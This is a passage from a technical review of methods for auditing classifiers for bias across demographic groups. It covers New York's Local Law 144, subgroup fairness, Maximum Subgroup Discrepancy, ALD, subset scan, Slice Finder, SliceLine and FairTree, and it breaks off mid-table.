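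The narrow scope let the auditors reach definite answers. The code calculated the ratio correctly, and the models did not use race or sex as an input. The auditors also tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the training data, and failed. They found that the software did not stop employees from uploading an untested model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

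Knowing the groups beforehand also helped with sample size. The data set pymetrics used for its fairness test typically held over 10,000 players, and the company built it so that each protected group had an equal share. An auditor who works from a log of real applicants has to accept the group sizes in the log. But pymetrics could balance only the groups on its list, which had no category for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders. The audit also doesn't establish whether the models passed Black women at a fair rate.

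### Measuring a known list with few queries

Some auditors have no log of the system's decisions, so they must submit cases to it and record its answers. Companies may restrict such queries, since anyone with enough answers can copy the model. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) look for a way to use fewer queries to measure the largest gap in selection rates between any two groups on a given list.

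An auditor can simply query the model on random people from each group and compare the averages, but halving the error takes four times as many queries. When both groups' rates are near 50%, measuring the gap to within 2 percentage points takes about 4,800 people per group. The auditor could instead reconstruct the whole model and measure the gap in the copy, but this takes more information than the audit needs and exposes the model, which the company wants to protect.

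Ajarra and Basu's auditor submits one person from each group at the same time, and the company returns only the difference between its two decisions. When the groups are women and men, the answer is +1 if the system selects the woman and rejects the man, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if it treats them alike. The average of these answers equals the gap in selection rates, however the auditor pairs the women with the men. The algorithm starts with a set of candidate rules that predict these answers, and each answer eliminates the rules that predicted a different one. The auditor needs fewer pairs because it submits a new pair only if the remaining rules predict different answers for it.

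In theory, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error, while random sampling needs a number proportional to 1/ε². For an error of 1%, these factors are 100 and 10,000, though the first must also be multiplied by a measure of how complex the candidate rules are.

The experiments used COMPAS, German credit records and data on students. The results show how much accuracy improved for the same number of queries, but they give no single figure for queries avoided. After 1,000 queries, the error was generally much smaller than with random sampling or reconstruction, although reconstruction was essentially exact whenever it identified the right model. On COMPAS, the error was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for an earlier method. Both errors are far below any disparity that an auditor would care about, so the improvement on COMPAS has little practical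 value.

A more useful result comes from Ajarra and Basu's simulation of a company that falsified its answers 40% of the time to hide a disparity. A more robust version of the algorithm submits many similar pairs and takes the most common answer. Its error on COMPAS rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while the error from reconstruction rose from zero to 0.074.

The method needs a fixed list of groups because every query contains one person from each group. It also assumes that one of the candidate rules is correct, which an outside auditor can seldom know, and that the company will agree to answer with differences between decisions. Such answers only partly protect the company. With two groups, an answer of +1 or −1 reveals both decisions, and a 0 reveals only that they were the same.

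### Groups too small for the list

New York's 2% rule has drawn the most specific criticism. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits often gave no impact ratio for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders because of the rule. The auditing firm Eticas.ai wants the city to abolish it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, its staff members Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024) compared the threshold with census figures for New York. If applicants mirrored the city's population, 6 of the 14 combinations of race and sex would fall below 2%: men and women who are Native American, Pacific Islander or of two or more races. They write that the law "systematically excludes" these groups. That is an overstatement, because the rule permits auditors to exclude the groups but doesn't require it, though auditors have evidently done so.

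In the city's own example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, who make up 0.7% of the applicants. An auditor could lawfully omit that ratio, and the lowest remaining one would be 0.81.

Defenders of the rule can point to the same example. The category has 17 women, and selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90. A tool that gave every applicant the same 47.5% chance would select seven or fewer of the 17 about 39% of the time. Printing 0.79 next to ratios for hundreds of people could lead readers to see a disparity where there may be none. The rule also keeps the evidence public, because the summary must still give the number of applicants and their selection rate, which are enough for a reader to work out the ratio.

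This is a good defence of a minimum size, but a percentage is a poor way to set one. The city's second example has 168 people, so a category of four exceeds 2% and the auditor must include it, even though one person's result changes its selection rate by 25 points. With 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a category of 1,900 people, although its selection rate would be accurate to within about 2 points. A minimum number of people would address the statistical problem directly, and large audits would then have to include many of the groups they can now omit.

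### Who writes the list, and what nobody thought to put on it

A company that cannot adjust the list of groups may try to influence the people who write it. Gerchick and colleagues cite an analysis by Groves and colleagues of the public comments on Local Law 144, which found that industry lobbying helped keep age, disability and pregnancy off the list. Lobbyists can guess which tests would be awkward without seeing anyone's data. An omission from a law also does more damage than an omission by one auditor, because every audit under that law repeats it.

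Supporters of fixed groups reply that lawmaking leaves a record. Groves and colleagues could trace the lobbying because the comments were public, whereas an auditor can drop a group without saying so and leave no record. Voters and campaigners can also press for a longer list of groups, though they have not yet obtained one in New York.

New York City's list is only a minimum, and auditors may go further, but nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues examined reported only the required categories. Consumer Reports describes a case in *New Research* in which a tutoring company settled a federal lawsuit alleging that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit that covered only New York's required categories would not have tested age. This kind of harm was foreseeable, since federal law has long forbidden age discrimination in employment, and a better list would have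 included age.

Some harms fall on groups that no legislator has thought of, and a longer list would not reveal them. Supporters of fixed lists can answer that Local Law 144 requires a new audit every year, so the city could add a group soon after someone discovered the harm. But that discovery would have to come from outside the fixed-list audit, for example from a complaint, a lawsuit or a search of the data.

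## The case for checking every combination of protected attributes

An auditor can respond to the gaps in a fixed list of groups by testing every group that the legally protected attributes can define, so nobody has to choose which combinations to examine.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) made the best-known version of this proposal in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They aim to prevent fairness gerrymandering, the pattern in the two-by-two table of race and gender, which they note can arise by design or by accident.

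The choice of groups must be limited, though, because an auditor who could define a group as "everyone the system got wrong" would find every system that makes mistakes unfair. Kearns and colleagues therefore allow only groups defined by a rule of a fixed kind, applied to the protected attributes. Two kinds of rule are common in this literature. A conjunction joins conditions with "and", as in "female and over 60". A linear threshold rule gives each attribute a weight and includes everyone whose total reaches a cut-off. If being over 60 counts for two points, being a woman for one and being disabled for one, a cut-off of three picks out everyone over 60 who is a woman, disabled or both.

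### Weighting a gap by the size of the group

Their definition, statistical parity subgroup fairness, requires this of every such group:

share of the population in the group × | overall selection rate − selection rate in the group | ≤ γ

Gamma (γ) is a tolerance that the auditor sets. A second version uses false positive rates and counts only people whose true outcome was negative.

In the earlier interview example, the software selected 500 of 1,000 applicants but only 20 of the 100 women aged 55 and over. These women are 10% of the applicants and their selection rate is 30 percentage points below the overall rate, so the product is 0.03. For 1,000 applicants, that equals the 30 additional interviews the women would have received at the overall rate. The software fails if γ is 0.02 and passes if γ is 0.05.

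The weighting gives large groups much more protection than small ones. At γ = 0.02 the limits are these:

| Group's share of the population | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 points |
| 20% | 10 points |
| 10% | 20 points |
| 4% | 50 points |
| 1% | no limit |

For a group that makes up 1% of the total, the formula would permit a gap of 200 percentage points. No gap can be that large, so a system could reject every member of the group and still pass. If the overall selection rate is 50%, no group's rate can differ from it by more than 50 points, so the formula doesn't protect any group of up to 4%. In New York's published example, Native American women would score only 0.0004.

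Kearns and colleagues say the weighting is statistically necessary because nobody can reliably estimate a rate from a handful of people. But the formula has the same flaw as New York's 2% rule, since it discounts groups that make up a small share of the data even when they have many members. In a log of ten million people, a group of 1% would have 100,000 members and still be unprotected.

The weighting also favours broad groups over narrow ones. Men aged 55 and over had a selection rate of 50%, so adding them to the women of that age halves the gap and doubles the share, and the combined group also scores 0.03. If the software had selected one fewer of these men, the combined group would have ranked as worse off than the women alone, even with selection rates of 49% for the men and 20% for the women. An auditor who looked only at the top-ranked group could misjudge who is harmed.

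### How many groups there are

For each yes-or-no attribute, a combination can require "yes", require "no" or ignore the attribute. Ten attributes therefore give 3^10 = 59,049 combinations, including the one with no conditions, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

When attributes have more than two values, the number of groups depends on how a group may be defined. With nine attributes of five values each, there are 6^9 combinations, or about 10 million, if a group names at most one value per attribute. If a group may accept any non-empty set of values, such as "under 25 or over 65", each attribute offers 2^5 − 1 = 31 sets and the total is 31^9, or about 26 trillion. Von Zahn and colleagues report about 38 billion for this case, although their formula appears to give the larger number. Their figure matches 15^9, the count for four values per attribute. A computer that checked a million groups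 a second would need just under eleven hours for 38 billion groups and about ten months for 26 trillion.

Checking every combination of many protected attributes can leave very few people in most groups. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) counts 56,008,799 possible conjunctions in Californian census data with 12 protected attributes and 138,554 people. Each person belongs to 4,096 of them, since a conjunction either names that person's value for an attribute or ignores the attribute, so the average group has about ten people. Most groups must be smaller still, because the average includes groups as large as "all women".

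Kearns and colleagues argue that this scarcity is less of an obstacle than it looks. Because of the size weighting, groups too small to measure cannot breach the tolerance. The number of people an auditor needs therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, not the number of groups. The remaining problem is computing time, since the auditor must find the worst group without checking them all.

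### Why no fast audit can be complete

Suppose a system selects half of all applicants, and someone tries to guess its decisions from protected attributes alone. If every group has the same selection rate, the guesses will be right half the time. In the interview data, the guesser can do better by predicting rejection for women aged 55 and over and selection for everyone else. These guesses are right for 80 of the 100 women in that group and 480 of the other 900 applicants, or 56% of the total.

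Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions noticeably better than a coin toss must pick out a group whose selection rate differs from the average. Finding a group with a disparity is therefore essentially the same task as finding a rule that predicts the decisions a little better than chance. Kearns and colleagues proved this equivalence, with some loss of precision in each direction.

Theorists call the prediction task weak agnostic learning. "Weak" means that the rule only has to beat chance by a little, and "agnostic" means that the learner does not assume that any rule of the permitted kind fits the data well. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve this task in polynomial time on every data set, even for conjunctions. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying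 every group does not meet this standard, because each added yes-or-no attribute triples the running time. Because the prediction and auditing tasks are equivalent, auditing every conjunction or every linear threshold group is just as hard.

This worst-case result rules out a method that is both fast and reliable on all possible data, but ordinary methods may still do well on ordinary data. The equivalence helps here, because any learning method that predicts the decisions on a particular data set can also be used to audit it.

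If such an audit finds a group, anyone with the log can check the result by calculating that group's rate. An empty result from a fast search deserves less trust, because the reader cannot tell whether the system is fair or the search failed.

### The learner and the auditor

Kearns and colleagues also designed a way to train systems to pass the test, as a game between two programs. The Learner produces a classifier (a rule that sorts cases into two classes) with as few errors as possible. The Auditor looks for the group with the largest weighted gap. If that gap exceeds γ, the Learner's next classifier has to balance its errors against a penalty for the gap. The Auditor then examines the average of all the classifiers so far, and the cycle repeats. The finished system keeps all the classifiers and picks one at random for each case.

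One version of the game provably comes close to the most accurate fair system in a polynomial number of rounds, if both programs solve their own tasks perfectly. Given the hardness result, nobody can count on a perfect Auditor. The researchers used a simpler version of the game in their experiments, along with a heuristic, a method that often works but has no guarantee of working. Their Auditor fits a linear regression that predicts the system's decisions from the protected attributes, and the regression's weights define a linear threshold group.

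The need for these checks depends on how often gerrymandering arises unintentionally. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on four public data sets to equalise false positive rates on each protected attribute separately, then ran the subgroup Auditor on the classifiers. On three of the data sets, these classifiers did much worse on subgroup fairness than classifiers trained with the game. On the fourth, which concerned law students and the bar exam, classifiers that were fair on each attribute were also fair on subgroups. The three failures were not equally serious. For data on school students, the weighted gap fell as low as 0.002, which is only 2 percentage points for a group of 10%.

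The gains were clearest on records of 1,994 US communities, where the task was to predict which had high rates of violent crime. The protected attributes were 18 measures related to race, such as the percentage of Black residents. With no fairness requirement, the classifier's error rate was 12% and the worst weighted gap was 0.026, equivalent to a gap of 26 percentage points for a group making up 10% of the data. The game brought the weighted gap below 0.005 but raised the error rate to 16%. In the earlier paper, eliminating the gap raised the error rate to about 21%, compared with 30% for always predicting low crime. On census income data, however, the game's results were still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds.

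All these figures depend on the heuristic Auditor. Any disparity it finds exists in the data, but it may miss a larger one, so the trained systems may look fairer than they are. Kearns and colleagues checked for this on the crime data by using only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and of Black residents, and testing 400 groups by brute force. At the start, 61% of the groups had a weighted gap above 0.02. After about 1,300 rounds, none had a gap above 0.0028. This is reassuring about two attributes but is little evidence about 18, where a regression has far more ways to miss the worst group. The experiments also measured fairness on the same records that trained the classifiers, so they do not show how well that fairness would carry over to new cases.

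### A guarantee for bell-shaped data

Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, get around the hardness result by assuming that the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). They also restrict the groups to linear threshold rules whose boundary runs through the average of the population. The auditor chooses a margin, and their algorithm comes within that margin of the worst weighted gap. For a fixed margin it runs in polynomial time, although the time may rise steeply as the margin shrinks. They describe it as the first efficient method with such a guarantee for a rich class of groups.

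The conditions are severe. A boundary through the middle of a bell curve cuts the population in half, so every group tested contains 50% of the people and none is a minority. Race and sex also do not follow a bell curve. Hsu and colleagues proved that if the boundary may lie anywhere, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish a system that is perfectly fair to all such groups from one that is measurably unfair to some of them. This holds even for Gaussian data and even if the algorithm need not name the group. They assume that learning with errors, a problem cryptographers use to build codes, is as hard as cryptographers believe.

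### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

Other researchers accept that the search may be slow and first ask how much data it needs. In *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025) compare two sets of people, such as those a system selected and those it rejected. For each combination of protected attributes, they calculate the difference between that group's shares of the two sets. The largest difference is the Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD).

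In the interview data, women aged 55 and over were 20 of the 500 people selected (4%) and 80 of the 500 rejected (16%), a difference of 0.12. This is four times their score of 0.03 under the earlier formula, and the ratio is no accident. Němeček and colleagues proved in 2026 that, for any group,

difference in shares = weighted gap / (selection rate × rejection rate)

With both rates at 50%, the divisor is 0.25. Because the divisor is the same for every group, the same group always ranks worst on both measures. MSD therefore also favors large groups.

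The case for MSD over older measures of distance between populations is that it needs less data. Total variation, for example, adds up the differences across every fully specified cell, such as "Black, female, over 60, disabled, married". In the worst case, the number of people it needs grows exponentially with the number of attributes. For MSD, Němeček and colleagues proved that the true value exceeds the measured one by at most

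4 × √( (2d + ln(2/δ)) / 2N )

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where d is the number of yes-or-no attributes and N is the size of the smaller set. To keep the same margin, an auditor who doubles the number of attributes needs at most twice as many people.

That growth is slow, but it starts from a high level. With ten attributes, 10,000 people in each set and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.14, so an audit that measured no discrepancy could not rule out one as large as the 0.12 for the older women. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take about 490,000 people in each set. The proof is more cautious than necessary. Counting the 59,049 groups exactly and applying a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) cuts the margin from 0.14 to about 0.055.

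In experiments on ten sets of US census data, estimates of MSD stabilized with data from far fewer people than estimates of total variation did. An older measure, maximum mean discrepancy, did about as well but does not identify a group.

### Finding the worst group and proving it

Němeček and colleagues find the group with the largest discrepancy using mixed-integer optimization, a general technique for problems that involve yes-or-no choices. One variable per condition records whether the group's description includes it, and one per person records whether that person satisfies the description. The auditor can set a minimum group size, which was ten people in the experiments. Solver software repeatedly splits the possible descriptions into smaller sets. It calculates an upper limit on the discrepancy of any group in each set, and discards the set if that limit is below the largest discrepancy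 found so far. When no sets are left to split, no conjunction that meets the minimum size can have a larger discrepancy than the best group found.

In the worst case this still takes exponential time, as the hardness result suggests. In practice, the solver finished within ten minutes in all but 13 of what appear to have been 250 runs, on data sets with up to 14 attributes and more than 5 billion possible groups. Those 13 runs all used data with many attributes and many people.

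The 2026 paper compared the same technique with the 2018 Auditor, which its designers had released as software called GerryFair. Němeček and colleagues drew samples of 50,000 people from each of five sets of Californian census data and used both methods to search for the worst group. They audited the true outcomes recorded in the data, such as who earned more than $50,000, not the decisions of a working system. For conjunctions, the solver found the worst group and proved that it was the worst. For linear threshold groups, the kind that GerryFair searches, it reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds without a proof, but the groups it had found by then showed consistently and notably more unfairness than GerryFair's. GerryFair may therefore certify a system as fair when a slower search can find a group that the system treats unfairly, a weakness its designers had acknowledged.

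The solver can also replace the Auditor in training. There are millions of groups, too many to give each its own constraint, so the method adds a constraint only when it finds a group on which a candidate classifier exceeds the tolerance. No run needed more than 47 constraints. The trained classifiers lost little accuracy, and for conjunctions their worst weighted gap on new data was mostly below 1.5 times the tolerance.

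Researchers disagree about how far to trust a solver's proof. Hsu and colleagues warned that solvers get part of their speed from rounding and from shortcuts in discarding possibilities, either of which can make a solver wrongly report that no solution exists. In an audit, that error would certify an unfair system as fair. Both papers by Němeček and colleagues use Gurobi, a commercial solver, so their guarantee is only as reliable as Gurobi's arithmetic. A solver's proof is still much stronger evidence than a regression that detects no unfairness.

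The search is now easy to run with an open-source toolkit, described in *humancompatible.detect* (2025), that can either look for the worst group by MSD or test one named group against a tolerance. Users need to read its output with care because MSD can differ from the gap in selection rates. For the women aged 55 and over, the gap in selection rates is 33 points, while their MSD is 12. The documentation, HumanCompatible's *Bias Detection*, makes the two easy to confuse by describing the score as the maximum gap between a subgroup and its complement.

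### The attributes and the kind of rule

All these methods start from a list of protected attributes that somebody has written. In HumanCompatible's demonstration the list is "Race" and "Age", so the search would never report a disparity that affects only women. For the crime data, Kearns and colleagues used 18 measures related to race and none related to gender, though they remark that the gender measures arguably should have been protected too. An interested party can therefore still keep Black women from being examined as a group by leaving sex off the list, which removes every combination that involves sex. A missing attribute is easier to notice than a missing group, since a reader has to check perhaps a dozen attributes rather than millions of groups.

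Someone also has to choose the kind of rule that defines the groups. Every conjunction can be written as a linear threshold rule, but not the reverse, so an audit of conjunctions can never be stricter than an audit of linear threshold rules. Němeček and colleagues prefer conjunctions because people can read them and because the looser requirement leaves room for more accurate systems. Both reasons are sensible, but they would also suit a company that wanted a lenient test. Conjunctions also require the auditor to divide age into bands. They suggest the American legal boundary of 40 for employment, which is the cut-point that made the age gap disappear in the interview example.

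Facebook's former rules on hate speech show that covering every combination of listed attributes can still leave out groups defined by an unlisted one. Kearns and colleagues recount that the company protected any group that such a combination could define, so Black women counted as a protected group in their own right. The list included race, sex, religion and serious disability, but not age. According to the headline of the 2017 ProPublica investigation they cite, the rules protected white men but not Black children.

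## The case for letting the data propose the groups

Fixed lists and complete sets of combinations both depend on someone choosing the right attributes first. Von Zahn and colleagues would instead give an algorithm every recorded characteristic, whether or not the law protects it. The algorithm then finds the groups with a disparity and describes them in short, readable rules. Such an audit could find that a lender refuses part-time workers over 60 unusually often, even if no statute mentions part-time workers and nobody had suspected a problem.

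Their algorithm, Automatic Location of Disparities (ALD), appeared at an IEEE conference on big data in December 2023. It needs only the log, so it works with any classifier. It can look for departures from statistical parity or equalized odds.

### How ALD works

ALD first splits the log in half at random. It uses one half to propose groups and the other to test them, because a group chosen for its large gap tends to look worse in the data used to choose it than in new data.

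In the first half, ALD grows 25 decision trees, randomized so that they differ. Each tree starts with everyone in one set and repeatedly divides people by one characteristic at a time. ALD uses a type called conditional inference trees. For each division, the algorithm runs a statistical test of whether each characteristic is associated with the system's decisions, picks the one with the strongest evidence, and looks for the best place to divide people on it, such as age 55. It then does the same within each part and stops when no characteristic passes the test. The final sets are the tree's leaves.

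ALD forms a rule for each leaf from the divisions that lead to it. In the earlier interview example, a tree that divided applicants at age 55 and then by sex would have a leaf for "aged 55 or over and female". ALD would apply this rule to the second half of the log. If the halves matched, the second would contain 50 such women, 10 of whom the software selected, and 450 other applicants, 240 of whom it selected. The chi-squared statistic is 20, so the disparity easily passes the test. Nobody had to suggest 55 as the cut-point or think of combining age with sex.

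ALD can rank the groups by magnitude, which puts the largest gap first, or by confidence, which puts the strongest statistical evidence first. For a gap in selection rates, the evidence depends on the size of the group as well as the size of the gap:

chi-squared = N × s(1 − s) × d² / r(1 − r)

N is the number of people tested, s is the group's share of them, d is the gap between the group and everyone else, and r is the overall selection rate. A group with 40% of the people and a gap of 20 points therefore ranks above a group with 5% of the people and a gap of 30 points.

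Ranking by confidence still favours large groups, but less than the weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues, which is s(1 − s) × |d| in the same notation. Their formula gave women aged 55 and over the same score as all applicants of that age. The chi-squared statistic squares the gap, so in the second half of the log the women score 20 and the whole age group scores about 11, and ALD would list the women first.

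The auditor still chooses some settings. The code published by von Zahn and colleagues treats every column except the decision as a sensitive attribute unless the auditor narrows the list. The auditor also picks the metric, the ranking and the maximum number of groups to report, which is three in the published example.

### Why a single tree can miss the two-by-two table

In the two-by-two table, the rates average out to 50% for each race and each gender, so no single characteristic passes the test. A tree that examines one characteristic at a time therefore makes no splits and returns the whole population as a single leaf.

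A single division by race would have let the tree find a gap of 40 points between the genders within each race. This kind of algorithm is called greedy because it always takes the step that looks best immediately, even when a step that looks useless could lead to a better result later.

Randomization gives the algorithm more chances to take that step. A random sample is rarely perfectly balanced, so race will sometimes look slightly associated with the outcome by chance. The published example sets the trees' significance level at 0.1, so a test of race in balanced data passes by chance about one time in ten. If 25 trees each had an independent 10% chance of dividing on race or gender, at least one would do so 93% of the time. The trees share much of their data, however, so their chances are not independent, and the true figure may be much lower. ALD needs only one such tree, because the resulting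 rule would easily pass the test on the second half of the log, with a chi-squared statistic of about 267 for a cell with a rate of 30%.

Research on ordinary random forests, which average the predictions of many trees, gives reason for caution. Two related papers study patterns that appear only when characteristics are combined. *Pure interaction effects unseen by Random Forests* (2024) showed in simulations that other ways of dividing people helped the forests fit such patterns. *Hidden variables unseen by Random Forests* (2023) examines a common kind of randomization, in which each division can use only a few randomly chosen characteristics. If only one characteristic is available, the forest must sometimes divide on race even when race looks useless. Yet in the simulated setting, the forests predicted best without this restriction. The result does not transfer directly to ALD, which searches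 for one good leaf instead of averaging all the trees. But ALD has a further obstacle, since its trees can skip a division if the one available characteristic fails the significance test.

Naming one attribute removes the problem in this example. FairTest, a tool by Tramèr and colleagues, also grows a tree greedily, but it chooses splits that strengthen the association between a protected attribute and the system's output. If a user named race, the tree would split people by gender at once, because race is strongly associated with the output within each gender. FairTest could still miss a pattern that balanced out across three attributes.

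### The synthetic tests and the older tools

Von Zahn and colleagues tested ALD on two synthetic datasets of 10,000 people over 100 runs, and took the results as evidence that it locates disparities effectively. They compared it with multivariate subset scan and the parameter instability tree, two older tools designed for somewhat different purposes.

Zhang and Neill's *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) adapted subset scan from methods for detecting anomalies such as disease outbreaks. The adapted method compares a model's predicted probabilities with actual outcomes and looks for the group whose odds the model most clearly over- or underestimates. A group can be defined by any set of values for each attribute. Checking every possible group would take too long, but sorting the values of a single attribute makes it quick to find the best set. The algorithm therefore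 optimizes one attribute while holding the others fixed, moves to the next, and continues until the score stops improving. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) extends this shortcut in a method called Conditional Bias Scan.

Subset scan is good at combining weak signals. Zhang and Neill planted a bias affecting 100 people in data with four attributes of six values each, and compared the scan with lasso regression, which keeps only the most useful predictors. When they spread the bias over eight related combinations of three attributes, the scan found 75% of the affected people on average and lasso found 35%. When the bias was concentrated in a single combination of two or three attributes, lasso detected it more often.

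A scan of this kind has difficulty with the two-by-two table. If the scan starts with the whole population, changing only the set of races or only the set of genders reveals no disparity, so it has to start from a narrower group. It also can't describe both disadvantaged cells in one rule, because any rule that includes both races and both genders includes everyone. A second scan could find the other cell, whereas ALD can return both cells as separate leaves of one tree.

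The parameter instability tree comes from *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (Chouldechova and G'Sell, 2017), which used it to find where replacing one model with another changes a disparity. One example compared a model trained on sex, age, work and education with a second model that also used race and marital status. The tree searched for groups in which the gap between men's and women's approval rates differed between the two models. This requires a second model and a named attribute, and an auditor using ALD would have neither. Outperforming it at locating disparities in a single log would therefore be weak evidence about the tree's value for its original purpose.

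### What ALD found in real data

Von Zahn and colleagues also ran ALD on the Adult data, a standard test set from the 1994 US census that records whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The leading group was married men, with a gap of about 23 percentage points in their favour. The algorithm found this group without anyone telling it to look at marriage or sex, but the result is weak evidence that it can find unfair decisions.

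The outcome in this test was income, not a model's decision, so ALD was describing American incomes in the 1990s rather than auditing a system. The leading groups were all advantaged, and they were near-duplicates. The chi-squared test treats an advantage and a disadvantage alike, since a group that does better than everyone else leaves everyone else doing worse. An auditor who wanted to know who was harmed would have to break down "everyone except married men", a mixture of married women and single people of both sexes. If the report had room for only three groups, near-duplicates could take up all three places with a single finding.

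ALD's second real test used the COMPAS records of American defendants and looked for departures from equalized odds. When von Zahn and colleagues ranked groups by confidence, African American defendants came above "Other", a small category for people outside the main racial groups. When they ranked the same results by magnitude, "Other" came first. African Americans make up about half of the defendants, so the evidence of a disparity was much stronger for them, although the measured gap was larger for "Other". A reader who saw only the top of the list could get a different idea of whom COMPAS affects depending on which ranking was used.

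Subset scan had earlier given a different answer again. Zhang and Neill ran it on 6,172 COMPAS records and found no significant bias along racial lines. They did find these groups:

| Group | People | Predicted to reoffend | Did reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than five prior offences | 1,215 | 60% | 72% |
| No prior offences | 2,085 | 38% | 29% |
| Men under 25 | 1,101 | 50% | 60% |
| Women charged with a misdemeanour, with a COMPAS score of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 | 202 | 38% | 21% |

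COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 rather than probabilities, so Zhang and Neill first fitted a model to convert the scores to probabilities. They found the lower two groups after correcting that model for prior offences.

ALD and subset scan gave different results on race because ALD compared error rates, while subset scan compared predicted risk with observed reoffending. ProPublica and Northpointe had disagreed over the same two standards, and letting an algorithm choose the groups did not settle which standard to use.

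The women in the last row also illustrate a drawback of allowing any set of values. It is hard to see why scores of 2, 3 and 6 should belong with 9 and 10 but not with 7 and 8. Zhang and Neill penalized complicated descriptions, and without the penalty the rule would have involved five attributes instead of three.

### Slice Finder and SliceLine

Engineers who debug models have a similar problem, because a good average can hide a group for which the model works badly. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a tool that looks for large, easily described groups with unusually high error. It measures error with log loss, a penalty that is heaviest when the model is confident and wrong. A group must pass a significance test and have a large enough effect size, which is the gap in average loss divided by the typical spread of losses.

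Slice Finder can grow a decision tree or use lattice search, a more exhaustive method that checks every group defined by one condition, then groups defined by two, and so on. Lattice search can find the cells of the two-by-two table because it still combines conditions that reveal nothing separately. It also allows groups to overlap, whereas a single tree puts each person in exactly one leaf. In experiments with planted errors, lattice search consistently located the affected people more accurately than the tree. Clusters of similar people, formed without regard to the errors, had an average effect size of around zero.

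To keep its reports short, Slice Finder does not search within a group it has already flagged. If it flagged applicants aged 55 and over, it would never report the women in that group separately, even if those women accounted for the whole disparity.

This rule does not prevent near-duplicates, because it compares descriptions and not the people they describe. Chung and colleagues trained a model to predict income on the Adult data, and the lattice search returned these five groups:

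| Group | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Husbands | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Wives | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Capital gain of $3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Capital gain of $4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |

Husbands and wives together number 13,869, nearly 99% of the married group, so three of the five results describe almost the same people. This test examined a model, unlike ALD's test on these data. But married people were much closer than unmarried people to an even split between high and low earners. That makes their incomes harder to predict, so a higher loss for them does not show that the model treated them unfairly.

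Chung and colleagues argue that Slice Finder can reveal violations of equalized odds, because a gap in accuracy implies a gap in some error rate. But groups can also differ in their error rates while having similar accuracy. On COMPAS, African American defendants had a much higher false positive rate than everyone else, but a false negative rate that was lower by almost as much. If half of the defendants in each group had reoffended, these gaps would nearly cancel, leaving total error rates less than one percentage point apart. A search for groups with high total error could then miss the gap in false positive rates, which is one of the best-known disparities in the field.

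In *SliceLine*, Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) objected that Slice Finder's shortcuts might miss the worst groups, and designed an exact search. Adding a condition to a group cannot increase its size or total error. SliceLine uses this fact to calculate the best score that any narrower group could reach, and skips branches that cannot beat the groups already found. On the Adult data, no run took more than 68 seconds. The search also handled 192 million advertising records in under 45 minutes, although it covered only groups with at most six conditions.

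An exact search finds the best group according to its scoring formula, so the formula matters. SliceLine's is:

score = α × (average error in the group / average error overall − 1) − (1 − α) × (number of people overall / number in the group − 1)

The weight α sets how much errors count relative to group size, and SliceLine reports only groups that score above zero. At 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe as balanced and list as the default in their pseudocode, no group can score above zero, because it would need more total error than the entire population. They used 0.95 in most of their experiments. At that weight, a group with 10% of the people must have an average error 47% above the overall average for SliceLine to report it, and a group with 1% must have more than six times the overall average.

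### FairTree

Slice Finder's lattice search and SliceLine both require the user to divide continuous attributes into bands first, which brings back the problem of choosing cut-points. *FairTree* (Debelak, April 2026) removes this step. It adapts a method that psychologists use to check whether a test question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability.

To examine age, FairTree sorts everyone from youngest to oldest and calculates each person's residual, the model's prediction minus the true value. It then adds up the residuals in that order, after subtracting the average residual from each:

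W = (running total of the centred residuals) / (σ × √n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the residuals and n is the number of people. If the model's errors are unrelated to age, W fluctuates around zero. If the model underestimates young people, W moves steadily away from zero and turns back at the age where the underestimation ends. The result is significant at the 5% level if W's largest distance from zero exceeds 1.358. For example, if the residuals of the youngest 200 of 400 people averaged 0.1 below the overall mean and σ were 0.5, W would reach −2, and FairTree would split the people at that age. One test covers every possible cut-point. FairTree repeats the test for the other characteristics, splits on the one with the strongest evidence, and continues within each part.

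FairTree also runs the test on the squared residuals, which lets it distinguish bias from variance. In Debelak's example, a program that grades essays shows bias if it consistently gives non-native speakers lower marks than they deserve, and variance if it grades some of them accurately and others arbitrarily, even if their average mark is right. Debelak suggests addressing bias by adjusting the training method and variance by collecting more or better data. The distinction is less clear for yes-or-no outcomes, because residuals also vary more in groups where the outcome is close to an even split. A well-calibrated model could therefore show a difference in variance between groups.

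Debelak compared this "fluctuation test" with SliceLine at a weight of 0.9 and with a second version of FairTree, which repeatedly shuffles people between groups to see how large a gap would arise by chance. Each simulated dataset had two equal groups and five yes-or-no attributes, only one of which mattered. The table gives the share of datasets in which each method flagged anything.

| People | True shift in errors | Fluctuation test | Shuffling test | SliceLine |
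|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 2.0% | 4.4% | 94.3% |
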